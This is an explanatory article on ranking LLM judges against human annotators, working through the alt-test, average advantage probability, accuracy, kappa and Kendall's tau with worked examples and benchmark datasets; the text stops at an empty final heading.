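# Ranking LLM judges by average advantage probability, accuracy and Kendall's tau

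## Why LLM judges are ranked against human annotators

An LLM judge is a large language model that labels, rates or compares items in place of a human annotator. The term usually refers to a model that grades the output of other models, but *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses it for any labelling of texts or images that people traditionally did. The wider sense is more useful because the problem of choosing a judge is the same in both cases.

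Judges of this kind have spread quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, went through 3,334 conference papers on language generation and found LLM judges in fewer than 1% of them before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, by which time human evaluation had slipped to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. (Language models did most of the reading for this count too, though people checked their work on a sample.)

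LLM judges do different kinds of tasks. In MT-Bench, one of ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues assembled, the judge reads two conversations between a user and different language models and assigns one of three labels: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. In SummEval, the judge rates machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In KiloGram, it looks at a tangram, an abstract figure made of flat pieces, and writes a few words about what the shape resembles. People's descriptions of one tangram included "flamingo", "ice skater", "kite" and "yoga pose".

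### Annotators in place of an answer key

A judge can be tested against the right answers when a task has them. Anyone can run a program and see whether it works, for example, but no similar check can determine whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4 for coherence. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) says that for tasks like scoring summaries, human judgment defines the correct label. Expert panels can sometimes produce labels that everybody trusts, but experts are expensive and hard to recruit, and Calderon and colleagues assume that no such labels are available.

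Human annotators also disagree with each other on some tasks. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and independently labelled 100 texts for each, following the same written instructions that they gave to 13 language models. Pairs of human coders agreed 99% of the time on whether a text contained negative campaigning, but only 53% of the time on whether it contained emotive rhetoric, which is about what coin-tossing would produce for a yes/no question. When a model and a person label a text like that differently, either may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings, and the comparison alone cannot show which. The instructions caused some of the disagreement. When the three rewrote them for one task, their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and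 1 is perfect.

Researchers ask several people to label the same items and pool the results, most commonly by majority vote, which selects the label that most annotators gave an item. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful social media posts about US elections, is a typical example. Three people labelled each post in each category, and their majority vote became the "ground-truth" label.

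Pooling annotators' scores into one label hides how much they disagreed, which *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls the "ground-truth illusion". In one of the paper's benchmarks, six people scored each of 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a code change, from 0 to 4 on how well it captured the change. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. The pooled label was the median, a common choice for ratings, and on the other 91.5% it differed from at least one annotator's score.

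### The usual measures on one small example

Suppose three annotators rate six summaries from 1 to 5, and two judges rate them as well.

| Summary | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Majority vote | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
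| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Accuracy is the share of items on which a judge's label equals the majority vote. Judge X matches the majority vote on four of six summaries, for an accuracy of 0.67. Judge Y never matches it and has an accuracy of 0.

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. With x for the judge's ratings, y for the majority vote and a bar for an average, the formula is

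r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

and the result runs from −1 to 1. For Judge X it comes to 2/√(2 × 5.5), or 0.60. Judge Y is always exactly one point too strict, so its ratings rise and fall in perfect step with the majority vote and its correlation is 1.00. Accuracy puts Judge X first, then, and correlation puts Judge Y first. Neither calculation contains a mistake. Correlation ignores a constant offset, while accuracy in its plain form treats a near miss as no better than a wild one.

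Chance-corrected agreement starts from the fact that two raters will sometimes match by luck, and more often when one label dominates. Cohen's kappa, the usual version for two raters, is κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed share of matches and Pₑ the share that the two raters' label frequencies would produce by chance. Judge X and the majority vote match on 0.67 of the summaries, and chance alone would give 0.31, so κ is 0.52. For Judge Y it is −0.29, worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters and copes with missing labels:

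α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected from the label distribution)

α can also take the size of a disagreement into account. For the three annotators in the table, α is 0.29 if every mismatch counts the same, but 0.79 if the calculation uses squared distances, because no two annotators ever differ by more than one point.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In one of the political science tasks, where few of the texts belonged to the target category, Nakamura and colleagues agreed with one another 90% of the time but had an α of only 0.37. On MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.827 between human judges and an α of 0.478. For each of the four language models in the same comparison, α is also well below accuracy, but both measures rank the models in the same order. A measure can therefore be misleading about how good judges are and still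 rank them sensibly, at least in this case.

None of this works for free text, because two people rarely describe a tangram in the same words. The usual alternative is embedding similarity. A separate model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average closeness between the judge's list and the annotators' lists.

### Replacing a person and ranking judges

A researcher with unlabelled texts may want a yes-or-no answer on whether a particular LLM judge can do the work of a human annotator. Or they may want to know which of six models is best, which requires a ranking. These questions are easy to confuse because researchers answer both with the same human labels.

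Calderon and colleagues devised the Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, to determine whether a judge can replace human annotators. It leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how closely the judge and that annotator each match the remaining annotators. A statistical test then determines whether the judge does at least as well as the left-out annotator, after an allowance, ε, for the judge being cheaper. The winning rate, ω, is the share of annotators against whom the judge wins this comparison. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

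The average advantage probability, ρ, is proposed for ranking judges. It uses the same leave-one-out comparison, without the significance test and the allowance. For each annotator left out, we calculate how often the judge fits the remaining annotators at least as well as that annotator does, and ρ is the average of these rates over all annotators.

Their results show why one number cannot both determine whether a model can replace annotators and rank the models. On MT-Bench, all six models they tested had a winning rate (ω) of 0, so none could replace the experts. But their average advantage probabilities (ρ) ranged from 0.68 to 0.77, with GPT-4o highest, which would help someone who had to choose one of the six. On Framing, a set of yes/no questions about climate articles, four models beat every annotator and tied at ω = 1, while their ρ values ranged from 0.83 to 0.92. The winning rate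 ranks models coarsely because it can take only four values when there are three annotators. It also does not measure the size of a win, and it changes with the choice of ε.

Later users of the test have reported both figures. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, used LLM judges for two evaluation tasks and ran the alt-test on 50 items from each, with three annotators and an ε of 0.15. On one task, the judge had a ρ of 0.89 against 0.81 for the humans and beat two of the three annotators. On the other, it had a ρ of 0.897 against 0.885 and beat all three. The judge could have a larger average lead on the task where it beat fewer annotators because the two figures measure different things. Omar and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the original paper, keep the figures separate in their newer test, which gives a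 pass-or-fail decision and a score for comparing judges whether or not they pass.

### The case against the conventional measures

The conventional measures are accuracy for labels, Pearson correlation for ratings and embedding similarity for free text. Calderon and colleagues make several criticisms of these measures, not all of which concern ranking.

One is that nobody has agreed on a pass mark. "Is an F1 score of 0.6 sufficient?" they ask, referring to a measure related to accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. The medical literature partly supports them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered ten studies that reported Cohen's kappa between LLM judges and human experts and found values from 0.59 to 0.88, which conventional benchmarks rate from "moderate" to "strong". A score is hard to interpret on its own because people do not reach the top of the scale either.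 In the example above, Annotators B and C each match the majority vote on four of six summaries, the same as Judge X, even though the majority includes their own votes. Omar and colleagues argue that the highest achievable score depends on the task, and that without knowing it one cannot tell a good score from a poor one.

A human baseline can, however, be used to set a pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first screens judges by their correlation with the human consensus, then requires an average kappa within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. Nakamura and colleagues similarly compare the two kinds of agreement. On their seven more reliable tasks, human α averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64. The missing pass mark is therefore more a gap in common practice than a defect of the measures. It matters mainly when deciding whether a judge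 can replace human annotators. Somebody who only wants the best of six judges can sort them by accuracy without deciding what accuracy is good enough.

The complaint about majority votes matters for ranking. On summary 3 in the table, a judge that answered 5 would agree with Annotator A, and a judge that answered 1 would agree with nobody, but both would get zero for accuracy on that item. Because ρ compares the judge with individual annotators' labels, it can credit the 5. Even so, Calderon and colleagues prove that in labelling tasks, a judge that repeated the majority vote on every item would reach a ρ of 1, the highest possible. The score suits research into what the annotators have in common. For research into the disagreement itself, as may be the case with offensive language, Calderon and colleagues suggest changes to the method.

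Another problem is that studies use different measures, of which the healthcare review lists nine in common use. An accuracy of 0.8 on one task is not equivalent to a correlation of 0.8 on another, so averaging them is not meaningful. Even within one task, the choice of measure can decide which judge ranks first, as with Judges X and Y. On any task, a ρ of 0.8 means that, on average, the judge did at least as well as the left-out annotator on 80% of the items. To compute ρ, researchers still have to define what it means to fit the other annotators, using exact matches for labels, distance for ratings and similarity for free text.

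Calderon and colleagues therefore claim that a single, interpretable score, ρ, can rank judges on every type of task. As evidence, they show that it mostly reproduces the rankings given by conventional measures. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Tau averaged 0.92 over the five labelling datasets and 0.84 over the rest, excluding SummEval, where it was negative. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones they tested, which were of the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation, but the claim is about the score.

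Close agreement with accuracy is reassuring about ρ, but it also means that accuracy would have picked much the same judges on those datasets. Using ρ can change a decision only where the two rankings differ, and there someone has to decide which ranking to trust, again without an answer key.

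## How the average advantage probability is calculated and what it rewards

Rankings by ρ and by accuracy can differ only because the two scores reward different answers. The easiest way to see which answers each one rewards is to calculate ρ by hand using the six summaries above.

### The calculation

Set aside one annotator, say Annotator A. For every item that A labelled, score how well the judge's answer fits the answers of the remaining annotators, then score A's own answer in the same way. Calderon and colleagues use a different scoring formula for each type of task. For labels, the score is the share of remaining annotators who gave the same label. For free text, it is the average similarity to the remaining annotators' texts. For ratings, it is the negative root mean squared error,

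S = −√[Σ(r − rₖ)² / K]

where r is the rating under test, rₖ are the ratings of the remaining annotators and K is their number. The minus sign makes a higher score mean a better fit, as in the other two formulas.

The judge gets 1 for the item if its score is at least as high as A's, and 0 if it is lower. The average of these ones and zeros over all of A's items is the judge's advantage probability over A. Repeating this for every annotator gives m such probabilities, and ρ is their average:

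ρ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

Annotators count equally in this last step, even if one of them labelled 30 items and another 300.

On the six summaries, leaving out Annotator A means comparing everybody with B and C. The table gives the sum of squared distances to B's and C's ratings. (Dividing by two and taking the root would not change who is closer.)

| Summary | Ratings by B and C | Annotator A | Judge X | Judge Y |
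|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 1 | 13 | 1 |

Judge X is at least as close as A on summaries 1 to 4, and Judge Y is at least as close as A on summaries 1, 3, 5 and 6. Both therefore have an advantage probability of 4/6 over A. Leaving out B also gives 4/6 for both judges. Leaving out C gives 5/6 for Judge X and 3/6 for Judge Y. The averages are 13/18 (0.72) for Judge X and 11/18 (0.61) for Judge Y.

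So ρ ranks Judge X first, as accuracy did, but the gap is much smaller than the one between accuracies of 0.67 and 0. Always being a point too strict still lowers Judge Y's ρ. Calderon and colleagues suggest that researchers who care only about the order of the items turn each person's and each judge's ratings into ranks before the calculation, which removes a constant offset. They also allow other changes to the scoring formula, such as giving a dermatologist's label more weight than an intern's.

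### Item-level ties and the reverse probability

An item-level tie occurs when the judge and the left-out annotator fit the other annotators equally well on an item, and ρ counts it in the judge's favour. Ties are common with labels and whole-number ratings because few different scores are possible. When two annotators remain, for example, a label can match neither, one or both.

Six summaries and three annotators make 18 comparisons. A judge wins a comparison when it fits the remaining annotators better than the person it is compared with does. Judge Y wins none, ties 11 and loses 7, so its whole score comes from ties. Judge X wins 3, ties 10 and loses 5.

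The definition has a mirror image, which is how often the left-out annotator fits the others at least as well as the judge does. This reverse probability also counts every tie, so the two add up to more than 1:

ρ + reverse probability = 1 + share of ties

The reverse probability is 15/18, or 0.83, for Judge X and 1 for Judge Y. The annotators did at least as well as Judge Y every time, so a ρ of 0.61 does not mean that Judge Y had even a modest advantage over them.

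### The alt-test and the winning rate

The alt-test uses both probabilities. For each annotator, it tests whether the judge's advantage probability is significantly higher than the reverse probability minus the cost allowance ε. The data for the test are the differences on individual items, which are −1 if the judge fits better, 1 if the annotator does and 0 for a tie. With d̄ for their average, s for their standard deviation and n for the number of items, the test statistic is

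t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

and a sufficiently negative t is a win for the judge. Below 30 items, Calderon and colleagues recommend a test that does not assume a normal distribution, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

Suppose that on 100 items a judge fits better than some annotator on 12, worse on 18 and equally well on 70. Its advantage probability is 0.82 and the reverse probability is 0.88, so d̄ is 0.06. With an ε of 0.2, t is about −2.6 and the p-value is about 0.006, so the judge clearly wins. It does not win with an ε of 0.1, because t is then only −0.7.

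The paper sets the allowance ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Its rationale is that experts cost more to hire, so replacing one saves more, and that a smaller allowance is safer when the annotators are unreliable. In its tests of four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The choice of ε between those values can therefore decide whether a model passes.

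Testing the judge against several annotators gives it several chances of a lucky win, and the tests are related because each annotator helps to judge the others. The alt-test therefore applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5% even when tests are related. With three annotators, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with limits of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027, respectively. The judge wins the comparison with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every comparison with a smaller p-value. Those wins determine the winning rate, ω.

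ω is coarse, ignores the size of a win and changes with ε, and it also depends on the number of items. More items make a real advantage easier to detect, so the same judge beats more annotators as the sample grows. When Calderon and colleagues varied the sample size with an ε of 0.2, the best model on most datasets began to pass before 100 items. With an ε of 0.1, it typically needed about twice as many. As items are added, the expected value of ρ stays the same and only its margin of error shrinks. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) relied on ρ because its 288 annotators had rated only ten pairs each, too few for the individual tests.

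### Why repeating the majority vote gives a ρ of 1

Calderon and colleagues call a judge with a ρ of 1 optimal. Besides the majority-vote result, they prove that a judge reaches 1 on rating tasks by giving the average of the annotators' ratings.

The proof for labels sets one annotator aside and compares how many of the remaining people the judge and that annotator each match. The judge gives the full panel's majority label. If the annotator gave the same label, the two tie and the judge gets 1. If the annotator gave another label, at least as many people on the full panel chose the majority label. Removing the annotator takes one vote from the annotator's label and none from the majority label, so the judge matches more of the remaining people and again gets 1. The argument also holds if two labels share first place and the majority vote picks one at random.

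For ratings, the proof uses the fact that the mean of a set of ratings has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to them. On the full panel, a judge that gives the mean therefore has a sum no larger than any annotator's. Leaving an annotator out doesn't change that annotator's sum, because their distance from their own rating is zero, and it cannot raise the judge's sum, so the judge still ties or beats the annotator. On summary 3, the ratings are 5, 4 and 4, and the mean is 4.33. The judge's sum is 0.22 against 2 when Annotator A is left out, and 0.56 against 1 when B or C is. A judge that must answer in whole numbers can also reach an average advantage probability of 1 by giving the whole number nearest to the mean.

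The theorem shows that ρ rewards agreement with what the annotators have in common. But with three annotators, many judges that differ from the majority vote also reach a ρ of 1.

### How much credit each label earns

If a task has unordered labels and the same three people label every item, the definition of ρ determines how much an answer is worth on each item, averaged over the three choices of which annotator to leave out.

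| The three annotators | Judge gives the most common label | Judge gives a label that only one annotator gave | Judge gives a label nobody gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 1 | not possible | 0 |
| Two agree, one dissents | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All differ | not possible | 1 | 1 |

When all three agree, the left-out annotator matches both of the others, and the judge gets credit only if it does the same.

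In the middle row, two annotators agree and one dissents. The dissenter, when left out, matches neither of the other two, so any answer from the judge is at least as good. When one of the two who agree is left out, the remaining pair has one person from each side. The left-out annotator matches one of them, and so does the judge if it picks either side's label. The judge loses the comparisons with the two who agree only if it picks a label that no annotator chose, and it still gets a third of a point from the comparison with the dissenter.

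When all three annotators give different labels, the left-out annotator never matches either of the others, so the judge cannot do worse and gets full credit for any label.

On summary 3, ρ gives a judge as much credit for answering 5, which only Annotator A chose, as for answering 4, which the other two chose. This holds whether the formula uses exact matches or squared distances. The choice of formula can still change a judge's score. If one treats the five ratings as unordered labels, Judge X rises from 0.72 to 0.78, because its 4 on summary 6, which the annotators rated 2, 1 and 2, now earns a third of a point.

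A judge that copied any one of the three annotators on every item would have a ρ of 1, because it would always give a label that at least one person gave and would never contradict a unanimous panel. With three people per item, ρ is therefore the same for a judge that repeats the majority vote and one that copies the least reliable annotator.

Getting full credit is usually harder when more people label an item. With two possible labels, siding with the minority gets full credit if the majority is only one vote larger, as in a 3–2 split, but only 1/5 if the split is 4–1. When only two people label an item and they disagree, any label gets full credit, including one that neither chose. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators because two provide no consensus to compare with, but MT-Bench averages only 2.05 per item.

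### Two judges that ρ and accuracy put in opposite order

If there are only two possible labels, three annotators cannot all differ and the judge cannot give a label that nobody gave. The only way left to lose credit is to contradict a unanimous panel. Accuracy also takes into account which side the judge chooses on contested items, where the vote is two to one:

ρ = 1 − (share of items on which the judge contradicts all three annotators)

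accuracy = ρ − (share of items on which the judge sides with the lone dissenter)

Accuracy can therefore never exceed ρ on such a task. The two measures rank a pair of judges in opposite orders if one judge is better on the unanimous items and the other is sufficiently better at agreeing with majorities. Suppose that three annotators label 100 items, agreeing on 60 and splitting two to one on 40. Judge P disagrees with the annotators on six of the unanimous items and agrees with the majority on every contested one. Judge Q disagrees with them on only two unanimous items, but agrees with the majority on just half of the contested ones, the rate expected from random guessing.

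| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 unanimous items | 54 | 58 |
| With the majority on the 40 contested items | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ρ | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Reverse probability | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Judge P beats Judge Q by 16 points on accuracy but trails it by 4 on ρ. The annotators cast 40 dissenting votes out of 300, so they match the majority vote 87% of the time on average. Judge Q's accuracy is well below that, yet its ρ is close to perfect.

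Which judge is better depends on why the annotators disagreed on the contested items. If the text allows both readings, Judge P's 40 matches with the majority mean little, and its six errors on clear items matter more. If one of the three annotators made a mistake, the other two are probably right, and Judge Q missed many easy items. Neither score shows why the annotators disagreed.

The alt-test does not distinguish between the two judges either. If the dissenting votes are split about evenly among the three annotators, both judges beat all three even with an ε of 0.1, so both have an ω of 1.

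The reverse probability does separate them. On these items it falls below 1 only when the judge fits strictly better than the person left out, which happens when a dissenter leaves and the judge has taken the majority's side. That is one of three comparisons on each such item, so

reverse probability = 1 − (share of items on which the judge sides with a two-to-one majority) / 3

Subtracting it from ρ gives 0.07 for Judge P and 0.05 for Judge Q, which restores the order that accuracy gave, though this will not always happen. The difference is a compromise between accuracy and ρ, because a judge that sides with a majority on a contested item gets a third of a point, compared with a whole point under accuracy and nothing under ρ.

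### A judge as good as the annotators can score far above 0.5

When ties are possible, 0.5 can be a badly wrong benchmark for the probability that one rater is at least as good as another. It would be the right benchmark if there were no ties, because two equally good raters would each win half of the comparisons.

Suppose a judge and three annotators are equally accurate, each right 90% of the time on a two-label task, independently of one another. All three annotators are right on 72.9% of the items (0.9³), and the judge contradicts them on a tenth of these, or 7.29% of all items. All three are wrong on 0.1% of the items, and the judge contradicts them on 90% of these, which adds 0.09%. The judge therefore contradicts a unanimous panel on 7.38% of the items, so ρ is about 0.93.

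Accuracy is a little lower. The majority vote is right on 97.2% of the items, and the judge matches it either because both are right or because both are wrong:

0.972 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.1 ≈ 0.88

Since the judge and the annotators are interchangeable here, the reverse probability is also 0.93. The judge fits strictly better on about 7% of the comparisons, the annotator fits strictly better on about 7%, and the remaining 85% are ties. A reader who saw only the 0.93 might conclude that the judge was much better than the annotators.

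The ρ of a judge that is exactly as good as the annotators also depends on how reliable they are. If the judge and the annotators are all right with probability p, ρ is 1 − p(1 − p)[1 − 2p(1 − p)]. This is 0.99 when p is 0.99, and it never falls below 0.875, its value when all four toss coins. A coin-tossing judge does worse against the annotators who are right 90% of the time, but its ρ of 0.64 is still well above 0.5. The reverse probability, that an annotator does at least as well as the judge, is 0.96, which shows how far behind the judge is.

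Real annotators do not make independent errors with equal probability, so these figures are not benchmarks for any particular dataset. A researcher can get such a benchmark without the model by calculating the reverse probability from the same labels as ρ. If it is higher than ρ, the left-out annotators fit their colleagues better than the judge did more often than they fit them worse.

### How interpretable ρ is

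Calderon and colleagues argue that ρ is easier to interpret than an F1 score, Cohen's kappa or a correlation, because it directly gives the probability that the judge is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator. This describes the formula correctly, provided that "good" means fitting the other annotators. ρ is also easier to explain to a layperson than a kappa of 0.52. But "as good as or better" covers both ties and wins, which are very different outcomes, and ρ does not show how much of the probability comes from ties.

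Comparing ρ between tasks can be misleading, because the judge with the higher ρ isn't always the better substitute for its annotators. In the paper's own results, Gemini-Flash had a ρ of 0.61 on KiloGram, where people and models describe tangrams in free text, and it beat 66% of the annotators. Mistral-v3 had a ρ of 0.81 on CEBaB-A, where they label opinions in restaurant reviews as positive, negative or unknown, but it beat only 10% of the annotators. Both groups of annotators were crowd workers, and ε was 0.1 in both cases. CEBaB-A also had more items per annotator, which should have made winning easier.

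Ties are the likely explanation. Two descriptions of a tangram almost never have exactly the same similarity to the others, so on KiloGram a judge as good as the annotators would score near 0.5, and a ρ of 0.61 is clearly ahead. On CEBaB-A, pairs of annotators gave the same label 86% of the time, which produces many ties, so an equally good judge would score much higher than 0.5. A ρ of 0.8 is therefore not equally impressive on every task, even though the scale always runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy and correlation have a similar problem, although the definition of ρ at least stays the same across tasks.

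The objection is weaker within one dataset, because all the judges face the same items and the same people, and picking the best of six doesn't require knowing which score would mark equality with a human annotator. How each item is credited still matters, because judges can have different numbers of ties, as P and Q do. The most extreme case is a judge that gives everything the same rating on a task where most ratings are identical. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that ties would let such a judge pass their test, and they recommend also reporting a measure like accuracy for tasks with many labels and unreliable annotators.

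Their main results list ρ and ω beside a conventional measure but omit the reverse probability, and they don't recommend reporting it, though adding it would take no extra work. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* reports a human figure next to each judge's ρ. If these figures are reverse probabilities, 70% of the comparisons would be ties on the task where the judge had the larger lead, and the judge would fit strictly better on 19% and strictly worse on 11%. On the other task, 78% would be ties, and the judge would fit strictly better on 11.5% and strictly worse on 10.3%, which are nearly equal.

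The newer test by Omar and colleagues includes a human baseline in the score it uses to compare judges. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the judge's and calculates the mixed panel's chance-corrected agreement. The judge's score is the average over all draws. Omar and colleagues advise using the score only to compare judges on the same dataset, and reading it alongside the agreement of the all-human panels.

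## Five labelling tasks in which the two rankings nearly agree

The invented judges P and Q show that ρ and accuracy can rank two judges in opposite orders, but not how often this happens with real models and annotators. It was rare on the five labelling datasets of Calderon and colleagues, where Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.92. How strongly this supports ρ depends on how tau works and on which judges they compared.

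### Kendall's tau on MT-Bench

The statistician Maurice Kendall introduced tau (τ) in 1938. To calculate it, take every possible pair of judges and check whether both rankings put the same judge ahead. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ-a = (C − D) / P

where P is the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n judges. Without ties, τ-a is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. A value of 0.6 therefore means that the rankings agree on 80% of the pairs and disagree on 20%.

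Two judges often have the same score, at least after rounding. Such a pair belongs to neither C nor D but still counts in P, so τ-a cannot reach 1 when there are ties, even if the two rankings are identical. τ-b corrects for this by taking tied pairs out of the denominator:

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(P − T₁)(P − T₂)]

T₁ is the number of pairs tied in the first ranking and T₂ the number tied in the second. (These are ties between two judges' overall scores, not the item-level ties that ρ counts in a judge's favour.)

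MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations, contains every kind of pair. These are the scores that Calderon and colleagues published for it:

| Judge | Accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-Flash | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-v3 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o is ahead of the other five judges on both scores, which gives five pairs in the same order. Gemini-Pro ties with Gemini-Flash on accuracy and beats the three judges below them on both scores. Gemini-Flash beats GPT-4o-mini on accuracy but trails it on ρ, so the two rankings reverse this pair. Both of these judges beat Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v3 on both scores, and Llama-3.1 beats Mistral-v3. Of the 15 pairs, 13 are in the same order, one is reversed and one is tied on accuracy:

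τ-a = (13 − 1) / 15 = 0.80

τ-b = (13 − 1) / √(14 × 15) = 0.83

The two judges whose order is reversed differ in accuracy by only 0.02, which is two or three of MT-Bench's 120 items. Most items also had just two annotators, who disagreed about a third of the time. When they disagreed there was no majority label, so accuracy on those items depends on how the researchers broke the tie.

τ takes no account of how far apart two judges are. It also treats a swap at the bottom of the ranking like a swap at the top, although somebody who needs a single judge cares mostly about the top. In a comparison of rankings of search systems, *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) therefore has a useful addition to τ-b: τ-AP, a variant that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily.

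### Rankings of judges, systems and items

Both rankings order the judges using the same human labels, so a high τ, such as 0.9, means that the two scores would lead to similar choices of judge. It does not mean that any of the judges is good, since both scores could rank six terrible judges in the same order, giving a τ of 1.

More often, the items ranked are the chatbots or other systems whose output the judge evaluates. One ranking comes from the judge and the other from people, so τ becomes a score for the judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, and had five recent models judge the same answers. The τ-b between each judge's ranking of the nine chatbots and the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for data visualisation agents, also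 uses τ-b to compare a judge's leaderboard with people's, and has separate measures for single grading criteria and whole tasks.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains why τ suits such comparisons. People use an automatic score to decide which of two systems is better, and τ measures how often that decision is right. The same reasoning applies to choosing between judges.

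Some studies compare LLM judges only with each other, not with people. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges each ranked the tested models, and τ between pairs of judges' rankings averaged 0.913. The paper suggests that the judges were responding to real differences in quality, but a bias shared by all four would also produce this agreement.

τ can also compare a judge's ratings with people's ratings item by item. On the six summaries from the earlier example, τ-b with the majority vote is 0.55 for Judge X and 1 for Judge Y, the same order as Pearson correlation gave. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, separate this from the ranking of systems. Their summary-level correlation compares different systems' summaries of one document and then averages over documents.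 Their system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all documents before making any comparison.

Averaging cancels many of the errors a judge makes on single items. In the Chatbot Arena study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only modestly with individual votes (Cohen's kappa of 0.30), but its ranking of the nine chatbots was one of the two closest to the users' ranking.

### The five datasets

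The labelling datasets vary widely in difficulty. In the table, agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave an item the same label, and Fleiss's kappa is a chance-corrected version for more than two raters.

| Dataset | Annotators | Items | Annotators per item | Possible labels | Agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | 8 crowd workers | 246 | 5.61 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
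| LGBTeen | 4 experts | 880 | 2.91 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench | 3 experts | 120 | 2.05 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Framing | 4 skilled annotators | 2,552 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| CEBaB-A | 10 crowd workers | 1,008 | 4.00 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

In WAX, annotators labelled word associations. They saw two words, such as "shark" and "sharp", with a person's explanation of the link ("shark teeth are sharp"), and chose the type of relation from a list that included synonym, location and part of a whole. Several relations can be defensible for one pair, which helps explain why two annotators agreed only a third of the time.

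LGBTeen comes from *The Colorful Future of LLMs* (Lissak, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether chatbots could give emotional support to queer teenagers. The researchers collected posts from a Reddit forum and had evaluators assess four responses to each post: the most popular human comment, one response from Google's Bard and two from ChatGPT, one of which followed special instructions. The evaluators answered ten questions about each response, such as whether its advice was safe and whether it sounded authentic. The main answer options were yes, partially, no and irrelevant.

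The alt-test version has 88 of these responses, each labelled by at least two people, and counts each question about a response as an item. Lissak and colleagues describe three evaluators, but the later paper's table of datasets lists four. The later results fit four, because several judges had winning rates of 0.25 or 0.75, which are possible only if the number of annotators is a multiple of four.

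For MT-Bench, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) generated answers to 80 questions with six models and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Calderon and colleagues kept only annotators who had evaluated more than 30 items, and only items that at least two annotators had labelled, which left three people and 120 items.

Framing has 22 questions about news articles on climate change, such as whether a story mentions winners and losers or contains a moral message. The annotators had backgrounds in social and political science and went through extensive training. The dataset table lists three possible labels, but the instructions to the judges allowed only yes and no.

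CEBaB-A is the easiest of the five for people. To test methods that explain a model's decisions, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (*CEBaB*, 2022) had crowd workers rewrite restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as making a description of the food negative instead of positive. Five workers then labelled how each text described the food, service, noise and ambiance. In a review praising the lobster and the decor but criticising a rude waiter, food and ambiance are positive, service is negative and noise is unknown. For the alt-test, Calderon and colleagues selected the ten workers who had labelled the most items in common.

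### Where the 0.92 comes from

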